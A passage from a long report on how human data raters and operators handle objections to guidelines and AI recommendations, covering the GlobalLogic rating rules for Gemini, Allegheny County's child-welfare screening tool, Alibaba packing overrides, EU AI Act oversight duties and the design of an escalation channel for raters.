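| Appeal of a quality score | Her label was right and the reviewer was wrong | Objections to rules that she followed |
| Team lead | Any objection, with a chance to explain it | A record that reaches the task owner |

A clarification log is a shared list of raters' questions and the task owner's answers. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* describes a similar question-and-answer stage, in which annotators tried about 50 samples and the researchers revised the guidelines before the main work began. This is a good time to object to a rule, because changing it doesn't require relabelling thousands of items. However, annotators invited to ask what a rule means may phrase their objections as questions, much as first officers hint at a captain's mistake.

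Appeals on crowdsourcing platforms come too late for most objections to instructions, because a worker appeals only after a task owner has rejected her submission. A rater who has followed a bad rule has no rejected work to appeal. To protest the rule through an appeal, she would have to break it first and wait for the task owner to reject her work. *Locating Risk* (2025) asked task designers in interviews whether they allowed appeals or messages from workers, which suggests that designers can choose not to.

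Annotators on *Multi-SFT* could flag an "instruction" (the request somebody had written for the AI model, not the annotators' guidelines) as incoherent or malformed, separately from grading the response. They could also write comments, which gave them at least some room to criticise the guidelines.

### Flags in an Urdu benchmark

*URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually clear rules for raters. The researchers built a test of 26,389 multiple-choice questions to measure what language models know in Urdu. Nearly half of the questions came from Pakistani exam papers without answer keys, so the researchers paid 17 annotators to supply the answers, with two assigned to each question.

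Annotators could choose an answer, mark themselves unsure, edit the text, or flag the question and explain why. They were to edit the text if that would repair the question, for example by restoring a missing letter. They were to flag the question if an administrator had to decide what to do because more than one option was right, none was right, the wording was ambiguous, a picture was missing, or the content was out of scope. They were not allowed to change a question's meaning or turn a wrong option into a right one.

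The software recorded every edit, so the researchers could see what an annotator had fixed. A nurse who borrows linen from another ward also fixes her immediate problem, but the people who supply the linen never find out.

Annotators could flag a question with or without answering it, so they could give the best available answer to a flawed question and still report the flaw. If a tool makes raters choose between answering and flagging, it records either the answer or the flaw but not both, and raters paid per answer have a reason not to flag.

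These are the results for the exam questions:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators chose the same answer | 14,459 | 82.3% |
| The two chose different answers | 1,611 | 9.2% |
| At least one flagged the question | 1,247 | 7.1% |
| At least one was unsure | 243 | 1.4% |
| Only one annotated the question | 5 | 0.03% |

The researchers kept only the questions in the first row. They counted flags first, so a flagged question that somebody was also unsure about appears only among the flags. Two annotators judged each question, which gave about 35,000 judgements and at least one flag for every 28. People evidently report problems when doing so takes a few seconds and a single flag removes the question.

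Most of the flags concerned garbled text or malformed options, and none of the five categories covered objections to the guidelines. Suppose an annotator thought the rule against "hyper-local trivia" was a mistake in a test of regional knowledge. She could email an administrator or answer the question without flagging it. If her partner also answered without flagging it and chose the same answer, the question would pass the check and nobody would know that they had both ignored the rule.

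In a survey afterwards, all 17 annotators agreed that the instructions were clear and the pay was fair. Few raters work in such good conditions, yet even this survey included no statement about disagreeing with a rule.

### The end of skipping at GlobalLogic

In December 2024 GlobalLogic told its raters that Google had changed the rule on skipping tasks. Until then, raters were to skip a task if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who receives a specialised question about cardiology. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which follows a TechCrunch report, quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

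Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a task if the prompt or answer was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected in internal correspondence that skipping had been meant to improve accuracy by "giving it to someone better".

Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson told Engadget that the change needn't make Gemini less accurate, because raters were only assessing what they understood. This defence is partly reasonable, since somebody who knows nothing about hearts can still notice that an answer is badly organised. But a GlobalLogic rater later told the Guardian that he had to check the *accuracy* of answers on astrophysics and mathematics,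 of which he had "no knowledge".

A note under the new rule is more informative than a skip under the old one, because the note gives a reason, while a skip can mean that the rater lacks expertise, is tired or dislikes the topic. The new rule also keeps her views on style. But a skip left a blank, which showed that nobody competent had judged the answer. Now there is a score instead, and anyone who uses the scores without the notes will treat it like any other.

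An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the notes. Suppose the company wants 1,000 ratings of medical accuracy. One rater in ten is an expert who judges correctly 95% of the time, and the others are right 60% of the time.

| Policy | Accuracy ratings the company uses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts skip, and the task goes to an expert | 1,000 | 95% |
| Everybody rates, and the company ignores the notes | 1,000 | 63.5% |
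| Everybody rates, and the company sets aside ratings with a note | 100 | 95% |

In the last case, the company could send the other 900 tasks to experts and recover what it lost. The first policy needs enough experts to do all the work, which may be why a company would want to restrict skipping. Neither policy helps with raters who wrongly believe they are experts.

Under the old rule, a rater who thought a guideline was wrong could also skip the task instead of following the guideline or entering a label that broke it. This would have stretched a rule meant for raters who lacked expertise, but it would have kept a misleading label out of the data. Without the option to skip, she has to comply, object or deviate.

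### Whether raters object or guess

No study seems to have directly measured how often raters silently deviate. The available research describes people trying to work out what the task owner wants, often with little help.

In 2019 researchers visited two annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and interviewed workers and managers. In one Sofia project, refugees and migrants marked damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. Only the company's founder had any idea what the client was building. The man who briefed the others and answered their questions said he didn't ask what it was. When labellers disagreed, they tried to work out which label the client would want rather than which one they thought was right. The researchers also noted some subversion by labellers, but 24 interviews can't show how common it was.

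More recent interviews suggest that many raters still have nobody to ask. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 experts on data for driver assistance and self-driving cars. They described missing channels for clarification, no means of flagging unusual cases, and guidelines as long as 140 pages. One said that without a feedback loop "mistakes get repeated". Another said that annotators had reported they could do better work if they knew what it was for. Most of the experts were engineers, researchers or quality specialists, so the interviews don't show how raters respond to these problems.

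Raters report pressure to guess. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers, of whom 87% said they regularly got tasks they were not adequately trained to do. More than half of those with a target time felt it was often too short for accurate work. A union helped to run the survey, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer, but the results fit what GlobalLogic's raters told the Guardian. One of them, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, said a supervisor had told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she was no expert on the subject.

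Other researchers have compared labels with written principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines *discretion arbitrariness* as the share of clear cases in which an annotator goes against the principles. A case is clear if at least one principle favours one of two answers and no principle favours the other. If 40 out of 100 cases are clear and the annotator goes against the principles in eight of them, her discretion arbitrariness is 8/40, or 20%. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports that annotators disagree even in clear cases, and describes this as "misreading or ignoring the text".

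Those are very different faults, and the workers may have had no written principles to ignore. One of the two datasets in the 2025 paper came from Anthropic, which largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Those workers weren't given the principles, so they can't have disobeyed them. The researchers also used a language model to decide which answer each principle favoured, so some of the apparent errors may be the model's. A task owner could use the same measure with the guidelines its raters were actually given to find cases worth asking them about.

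The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that outsiders can't check whether commercial models behave as the annotators' guidelines specified, because companies keep this work private. A company could compare its own guidelines with its model's behavior to look for rules that the model consistently fails to learn. Raters quietly rejecting a rule would be one possible cause, among possibly many.

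### How to tell deviation from noise

The raters who silently marked accurate medicine doses as harmless could be mistaken for people who had misread the guidelines. A slip, a guess or an honest judgement on a borderline item can produce the same label.

The task owner should be able to tell these causes apart by looking at more than the label. The table lists the pattern expected from each, though nobody seems to have tested the whole set on raters.

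| Cause | Her label when she sees the item again | Where her unusual labels fall | What she thinks the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | Usually changes | Scattered | Correct |
| Guess | Often changes | Items outside her knowledge | Correct |
| Misreading | Stays the same | Items under one rule | Wrong |
| Honest judgement | Mostly stays the same | Borderline items | Correct |
| Silent deviation | Stays the same | Items under one rule, including clear ones | Correct, if she answers honestly |

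Showing people the same item twice takes little effort, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported doing this.

Speed is another clue to whether an annotator is careless. *CEI* (2026), a test of how well models grasp implied meaning, flagged annotators who answered in under three seconds or gave the same label to more than 80% of their items. Its researchers then sent the hardest disagreements to experts instead of assuming somebody had been careless. A silent deviator would pass the speed test because she reads the item and thinks about it. She might fail the repeated-label test if most of her items fall under a rule she rejects, and the task owner would then wrongly conclude that she wasn't paying attention.

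*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers. Annotators who went back and forth between them at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the researchers took as a sign of indecision. Somebody who has already rejected a rule has less reason to hesitate, so an unusual label on a clear item, chosen with little back-and-forth, might be worth checking for deliberate deviation. This is a guess, since nobody in the study was known to be deviating. The annotators also chose a reason for each preference, such as "More Accurate" or "Less Harmful", but none of the options was that the guidelines were wrong.

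Clarifying the guidelines beforehand prevents some misreading. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, which used a pilot, reports that all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items, and treats this as evidence that unclear guidelines weren't the main cause of disagreement. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of labels. If annotators chose at random, all five would differ on about 30% of items with ten labels, but on only 3.8% with five. The measure would also miss almost all silent deviation. If two of the five annotators reject a rule and the others follow it, the labels split two against three, which the measure doesn't count.

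The most direct test is to ask raters separately what the guideline requires and which label they think is right. A rater who explains the rule correctly but has been labelling against it hasn't misread it. However, answering could mean admitting that she knowingly broke the rule, so the task owner would need to promise not to punish her, or use a method like the garbled survey of Bangladeshi garment workers.

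An experiment could help separate misreading from disagreement without asking raters to confess. Suppose raters break a rule on 20% of the relevant items. The company randomly gives some raters clearer wording, and others the clearer wording plus the reason for the rule. If the first group breaks the rule on 8% of items and the second on 3%, then misreading probably caused about 12 points of the original 20. Adding the reason removed another five, which suggests that some raters had understood the rule and disagreed with it. The last three points could come from slips or from raters who still disagreed with the rule. The division is approximate, because the reason might also have made the rule easier to understand.

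Few projects investigate disagreements this far. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a large review of how language researchers report their annotation, sorts the ways of handling a disagreement into categories such as majority vote, expert decision, discussion and keeping every annotator's label. Apart from a catch-all, none of the categories involves changing the rule.

### Why speaking up is costly

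A rater who writes a comment usually has to do it in her own time or take time from the task. One of GlobalLogic's raters told the Guardian that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a paper on crowdsourced work with disturbing content, workers called feedback one of their few ways to assert themselves. But they could be too tired or upset to give any after a task, and one suggested paying workers for it. Task designers also said they struggled to get enough feedback.

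Quality scores based on agreement with other raters create a different risk. Suppose a rater needs 90% agreement to stay on a project. She agrees with the majority on 95% of ordinary items, but one item in ten falls under a rule she rejects. If everybody else follows that rule and she never does, her score falls to 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, and she loses her place. But if everybody else ignores the rule, she would get the same failing score for following it. This scoring penalizes raters who differ from the majority, even when the majority is deviating from the instructions.

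Raters can also lose pay for disagreeing. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the instructions or the data may have been at fault. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed had to hold consensus meetings. The meetings could have revealed a bad rule, but one worker said "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

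Guidelines may also change before anybody answers an objection. The same worker said the rules changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater whose work came to consist entirely of extreme material, said that Gemini had once been forbidden to produce racial slurs. Under guidelines from April 2025, the model could repeat a slur or other abuse that the user had typed without raters counting it as a safety violation. Google said its hate-speech policy had not changed. A rater who disagreed with the guidelines would have had to pass text she thought harmful, and may not have known why repeated slurs were treated differently. The Guardian doesn't report whether any raters still marked such answers as violations.

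Outsourcing makes it harder for an objection to reach the person who can change the rule. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that car makers' requirements may not go directly to suppliers, and are incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. A complaint has to pass back through the same firms, and each may prefer not to bother its customer. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say restrictive non-disclosure agreements also make workers afraid to organise for better conditions.

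### The 2025 dismissals

In August 2025 more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs, according to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025). Most worked for GlobalLogic. Workers told WIRED that the cuts came amid attempts to quash their protests over pay and job insecurity. Particle.news reports that at least two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise, alleging that they had lost their jobs for organising and speaking up.

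GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian, which had reported on its layoffs that September. Google told the newspaper that its suppliers employ the raters and assign them to its products temporarily. Neither response addresses the accusation of retaliation. GlobalLogic had been laying people off since the start of the year, and its reported plans to automate rating, rather than retaliation, could explain the cuts. Managers might also have used a planned layoff to remove particular people, but we can't tell from the total number of layoffs whether they did.

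The protests were about pay and security, not the rating guidelines, so the dismissals don't show what happens to a rater who says a rule is wrong. But other raters may not draw that distinction. Several of those who criticised their work to the Guardian asked it not to print their names, one for fear of professional reprisal.

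## Operators who override AI recommendations

When an operator overrides an AI system, the software usually stores both its recommendation and her decision. This makes overrides easier to detect than a rater's departures from her guidelines, which produce labels that look like any other. An employer can count overrides without asking operators about them, but the count does little to explain why they happened.

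### Open and hidden overrides

Suppose a bank employee reviews payments that a fraud model recommends blocking. If she releases one, the log shows that she disagreed with the recommendation. If the software has a field for reasons, she can add that the customer's daughter has just moved abroad.

She could also get the payment through without an override. She might falsely change its category from "new payee" to "family" so that the model gives it a lower score. Or she might accept the block, then ring the customer and explain how to split the payment into sums small enough to go through.

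| What the operator does | What the log shows | What her employer doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the model | She disagreed | Why |
| Overrides it and gives a reason | She disagreed, and what she said about it | Whether the reason is true or complete |
| Changes an input to move the score | She and the model agreed | That she disagreed, and that the input is false |
| Accepts, then does something else | She and the model agreed | That she disagreed, and what she did |

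Only the last two are silent deviation. They also make the log less reliable as evidence, because it records both as agreement. The reasons workers give can be nearly as uninformative, as with the nurses who mostly reported only that a barcode wouldn't scan.

Making AI recommendations harder to override may reduce overrides without increasing workers' agreement with the recommendations. The Shopifreaks newsletter item *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports that managers have been bypassing software that recommends staffing levels. Some complained that it proposed cuts after a brief slowdown in packages. In a planning document, Amazon called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". If managers can no longer refuse a recommendation they think is foolish, some may start entering whatever figures produce a better one.

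### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see what operators do when a recommendation is wrong. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which used public records to predict whether a court would place each child outside the home and whether somebody would report the family again. The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the family's highest score.

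If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

The tool's database queries sometimes returned zero when they should have found a record. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases from the tool's first 17 months and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

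Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Their choices look sound, because more than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% in the second. Staff also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake, even though declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval.

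Staff may not have realised the scores were wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct in the county's main system. Many had also done the job before the tool existed. A worker who relied mainly on the call and the records would have departed from the wrong scores more often than from the right ones, even without suspecting a fault.

The tool did influence staff decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reanalysis by the same three researchers, found that after the tool arrived, the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those whose correct score put them in the mandatory group and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

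The reanalysis weakens the claim about supervisors' approval. It found only 41 cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, so the 57% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be chance. Fogliato and colleagues also found signs that the wrong label had swayed staff, who investigated these cases more often than similar unlabeled cases. Those investigations led to services less often. Neither result met the study's 1% standard for statistical significance, but both fit the idea that needing approval discourages some justified overrides. Staff could have overridden the wrong labels more often than the right ones and still have followed them too often.

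The finding about low scores held up better. Staff more often investigated families whose risk was underestimated than families with the same correct score and no error, and those investigations more often led to services. However, the fault did not affect families at random, and Fogliato and colleagues point out that the affected families may have been at higher risk than even the correct score suggested.

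### How the fault came to light

The county told the Associated Press that the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores for more than two years (*An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, 2022). Neither the county nor the researchers have explained how the county found the fault, and nothing in their accounts suggests that overrides alerted anyone to it.

Nearly three-quarters of call screeners surveyed six months after the launch said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). They told a supervisor, checked the data themselves or contacted the technology staff. The county fixed two early problems with clients' identification numbers in November 2016, but the wrong scores continued.

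The county admits its early quality checks were inadequate and relied on analysts to spot strange data by hand. It also says some of the tool's code read from tables that staff hadn't yet filled in at the time of the call. That would produce false zeros, though the county doesn't say it caused this fault. It has since added a way for staff to report scores that look wrong.

An analyst could have used the overrides to decide where to look for errors. She could have picked 20 families with low scores whom staff had investigated anyway, and compared the tool's inputs with each family's file. She would probably have found the false zeros. Counting overrides wouldn't have been enough, because staff also disagreed with scores for many other reasons.

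In late 2017, staff were short of people and had too many calls, so they departed from the procedure and began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool. Some families in the last group received a high score when the tool was run a week or two later. Front-line managers didn't report the problem, and the county says it was lucky to discover it. The county now tracks the time between each report, its score and the decision. Staff were coping with the workload rather than objecting to the tool, but a log of overrides would have missed what they did because it covers only cases in which staff have seen a recommendation.

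### Whether the workers were right

Over the life of the first version, staff investigated 61% of the mandatory cases, overriding the tool in the other 39%. Supervisors had to justify each override in writing. The county reviewed the overrides and concluded that staff disagreed with the tool too often. In 2019 it was considering a stronger approach to bring the most extreme cases into line with the scores. Eubanks (2018), a critic of the tool, instead took an earlier override rate of 30% as a sign that the tool was wrong unacceptably often.

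The override rate can't show whether staff were right to override, because it would be the same however many of the overridden families needed services. Of every 1,000 mandatory cases, staff investigated 610 and overrode 390. Of the investigated cases, 45% led to services. If the overridden families needed services just as often, staff missed about 176 of them. If only 10% did, staff missed 39 and spared 351 families a needless investigation.

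The county could narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the overridden cases. But an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, and some of the families in the sample would go through one only to help the county check its staff.

The screeners' reasons for overriding recommendations were more useful than the override rate. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, many of the overridden cases involved older children and allegations that didn't feel like abuse to the screeners. The county replied that hospital data showed these children were at higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. Both sides may be right, because a teenager can be in danger without a neglect investigation being the best way to help. The county says it should consider giving such teenagers other kinds of support, an idea it could not have reached by counting overrides.

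Screeners also changed the tool by asking for its second version, launched in November 2018, to take account of the current allegation. The county agreed because this made the screeners more confident in the score.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, later interviewed hotline workers about how they used such scores and what they wanted from them. A companion study, summarised in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes a worker who discounted a prison term from ten years earlier because it had "nothing to do with what’s going on today". The worker disagreed with how the tool weighs evidence. Without a stated reason, an override like this could equally have come from a worker who had noticed a false zero, which would need a quite different response from the county.

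Whether the overrides made decisions fairer depends on the comparison. Fogliato and colleagues report these rates of investigation:

| | Cases involving Black children | Other cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone, investigating as many cases | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Staff kept the racial gap in screening decisions well below what the Allegheny tool would have produced alone, but the gap was no smaller than before the tool was introduced. Newer studies are more favorable to such tools. Rittenhouse (2026) finds that the Allegheny tool did reduce the disparity in screening decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in which child-protection workers received an algorithm's score, found smaller racial disparities among low-risk children. Workers may correct a tool's mistakes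 in some cases and use the tool to correct their own in others.

### Bigger boxes at Alibaba

An employer can also learn from overrides without asking for reasons. At warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm prescribes which items packers should put in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed them down.

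The researchers distinguish two causes of deviation. In an *information deviation*, the packer knows something that the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, she can't follow the instructions exactly or doesn't want to, perhaps because the order contains many items or awkward shapes. She may try to fit everything into the prescribed box, then give up and fetch a larger one.

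Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which orders packers were likely to move to a larger box. For those orders, a new version of the algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start. In a large field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. For the targeted orders, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new version, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

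The time saved is better evidence of improvement than the fall in switching, because people will depart less often from an instruction if the company changes it to match what they already do, whether or not the work improves.

A larger box also costs more, so it makes sense to prescribe one only when a switch is fairly likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the larger box costs an extra 1 and that a packer who switches loses time worth 3. A switch then costs 4 in total, so if the chance of a switch is *q*, prescribing the small box costs 4*q* on average. Prescribing the large box costs 1, which is cheaper when *q* is above 25%. The large box would therefore be cheaper at 29.5%, but not at the warehouses' overall deviation rate of 5.8%.

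Alibaba could learn from its packers' overrides because it could measure the results. It knows what a box costs and how long packing takes, and it can test a change on thousands of orders without harming anyone. It never had to decide whether a particular packer had shown skill or made a mistake. Allegheny County couldn't safely do the same, because a tool that learned to predict screeners' overrides would copy their mistakes and prejudices along with their good judgement. Staff would then appear to agree with the tool more.

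Logs can still show which operators depart from recommendations most often and where disagreement clusters, for example in one type of case, on one shift or after a software update. They can also show whether departures lead to better results, if someone measures the results of both choices. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes such a study at a large retailer. Managers who overrode sales forecasts improved them when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when responding to pressure from others or to badly designed incentives. The retailer could check its forecasts against later sales figures, whereas hotline staff rarely learn what an investigation would have found in a family that nobody visited.

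### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse their output and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. The power to stop a system resembles the stop-work authority of industrial workers, except that it halts a machine.

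Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

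None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Neither article requires operators to say why they overrode a system, or anyone to reply if they do. The duty to report a risk falls on the employer, so an operator who suspects a fault has to convince her employer first. If a hotline covered by the Act used Allegheny's tool, its staff could override every wrong score they recognised, as Article 14 is meant to allow, but the database would keep returning zeros.

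### Time to check

An operator may have the authority to override a system but too little time to decide whether to do so. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

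Some participants had better experiences when they used what they had learned about the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded unfairly, or when they concentrated on borderline answers. Suppose the AI has misgraded eight of the 82 answers, and a participant checks 20. If she picks them at random, she will examine about two of the mistakes. If six of the mistakes are among the 20 most borderline answers, and she can identify those answers and checks them instead, she will examine six.

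The time limit was artificial, and the participants were experts in their subjects rather than people who oversee AI for a living. Even so, the conditions differed sharply from those in Allegheny, where a screener typically spends 30 to 60 minutes on a report. The hotline's staff may have handled wrong scores well largely because they still did most of the original job. An employer that brings in AI to save labour will be tempted to cut the time staff spend on that work.

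Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct (she isn't exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. The workshops suggest that motivation is easy to lose. Participants wanted to know what their role was, to contribute something meaningful and to share experiences with other overseers.

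*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. It also distinguishes correcting single outputs from watching for patterns across many. A radiologist can correct an AI system's report on one patient, but a developer has to retrain the system if it keeps making the same mistake. Unless the hospital passes her corrections on to the developer, the next radiologist will have to catch that mistake too.

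## How to build an escalation channel into an AI pipeline

Many rating projects have a comment box or a team lead, but a rater's objection can still fail to reach the person who writes the guidelines, or get no answer. Suppose a company wants to fix both problems for 200 raters who judge a chatbot's answers, some on its own staff and the rest working for a vendor. Researchers have tested several parts of the channel it would need, mostly on crowdsourcing platforms, but nobody seems to have tested them all together. Parts described here without a source are proposals.

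### Finding bad rules early

A guideline is easiest to correct before anybody has used it. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes a toolkit for crowdsourced tasks, cites an earlier study in which 12 of 56 tasks had incomplete instructions.

*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested a way to find gaps in instructions in advance. Even the question "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves open whether a wolf or a wax sculpture of a dog counts. In the paper's method, workers search the internet for cases that the instructions don't settle, the task owner rules on some of them, and the rulings go into the instructions as examples. In image-labelling experiments, workers then labelled more accurately.

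This method finds unclear rules, but a rater may understand a rule and still reject it. The company could therefore ask raters in its pilot which guidelines they would change and why.

### Separate fields for the answer and the objection

Each guideline needs a number, and the rating screen needs two fields. The rater must enter the label the guidelines require in the first field, "My answer under the guidelines". She can use the second, "I think this guideline is wrong", to enter the guideline's number, the label she would prefer and a one-line explanation.

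Suppose 30% of raters reject the invented rule that any answer stating a medicine dose is harmful. Three raters for each of the 200 items make 600 judgements. If the dissenters use both fields, every item gets the label the rule requires, and the company also receives about 180 objections to it.

*Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) gives a practical reason to ask workers for a clear decision first. The tool shows workers an item and asks whether it has more than one correct answer under the instructions. Workers who say yes suggest a clarification, and those who say no write a test question. In an early version without that first question, some workers put their explanations in the wrong part of the form. The two follow-up tasks take about equal effort, so workers have little reason to answer falsely to avoid work.

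The objection field should be optional. Pradhan and colleagues cite early research in which required comments produced a lot of unhelpful text. The field should also be short, because a rater who judges 40 items an hour has only 90 seconds for each. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a new reporting system that nurses on two hospital units tried and liked, but the time per report rose from 10 minutes to 15.5.

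### Questions, objections and pauses

Raters need signals for different levels of urgency, just as Toyota's workers can call for help before the line stops. The time limits in this table are only suggestions.

| Signal | What the rater means | Who answers | Time limit | What happens to the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | I don't know what this guideline requires | Responder | 10 minutes | It waits while she rates other items |
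| Objection | I know what it requires and think it is wrong | Owner of the guidelines | Two working days | It keeps its label but stays out of the training data |
| Pause | Carrying on could hurt somebody or spoil a lot of work | Responder | 10 minutes | She stops rating items of this type |

A rater who asks for a pause moves to other work at the same pay, and the responder decides whether the other raters should stop as well. If the responder doesn't respond within the time limit, the software pauses that type of item for all raters.

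An objection should still count if the rater chooses the wrong signal. In *Beyond the report*, a study of English maternity services, uncertainty about what staff should report led to duplicate and missing reports. If the responder can change a question to an objection, or an objection to a pause, raters don't need to worry about choosing the right signal.

### How fast an answer has to be

In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) tested the value of answering workers' questions quickly. They wrote 34 web-search tasks with 65 deliberate ambiguities, such as asking for the release date of "Harry Potter" without naming the film. The 304 workers could ask a question or edit the instructions, and either way had to guess what the task owner wanted. Some then waited for a reply, which the researchers promised within three minutes, while others carried on with their guess.

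| What the worker could do | Correct results |
|---|---|
| No way to ask | 39% |
| Ask a question and carry on with a guess | 41% |
| Edit the instructions and carry on | 40% |
| Ask a question and wait for the reply | 63% |
| Edit the instructions and wait | 64% |

Workers who carried on did no better than those with no channel, because wrong guesses spread to other workers and cancelled out the benefit of right ones. Waiting added little time, since the median time to finish a task was 173 seconds with a reply and 136 without. But the researchers answered the questions themselves and knew every ambiguity they had planted, while a responder on a real project would sometimes have to ask somebody else.

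The experiment covered unclear instructions but not disputed ones. A rater who objects to a clear rule knows what it requires, so she can keep following it while the owner of the guidelines considers her objection.

The responder must be a particular person on each shift. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations have to assign people to human oversight and train them. The software can help by recording who must respond. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a log of this kind for a system that writes medication instructions for patients. It records what triggered a review, which passage is in question and which role must resolve it. The alerts go from software to a reviewer, and the paper reports no user study, but a rating project could keep the same record of its raters' signals.

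### How many responders

In a hypothetical pipeline, 200 raters each judge 40 items an hour and flag 1% of them, which produces 80 flags an hour. A responder who spends three minutes on each flag clears 20 an hour, so the channel needs four responders to keep up.

Four responders could clear 80 flags only if they were never idle. But flags arrive irregularly, so responders sometimes have nothing to do, and four people have no spare capacity to make up that time. Their backlog therefore tends to grow without limit.

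The standard queue model assumes that flags arrive at random, that handling times vary randomly around an average, and that the next free responder takes the next flag. If *C* is the chance that all the responders are busy, the average wait in hours is

*C* / (flags they can clear per hour − flags that arrive per hour)

With five responders, *C* is 0.554, so the average wait is 0.554/(100 − 80) = 0.0277 hours, or 100 seconds.

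| Responders | Share of their time spent on flags | Chance that a flag has to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 67% | 28% | 26 seconds |
| 7 | 57% | 14% | 8 seconds |

The rater also waits while the responder handles her flag, which adds three minutes on average. In this model, about 10% of flags would miss a ten-minute limit with five responders, and about 5% with six.

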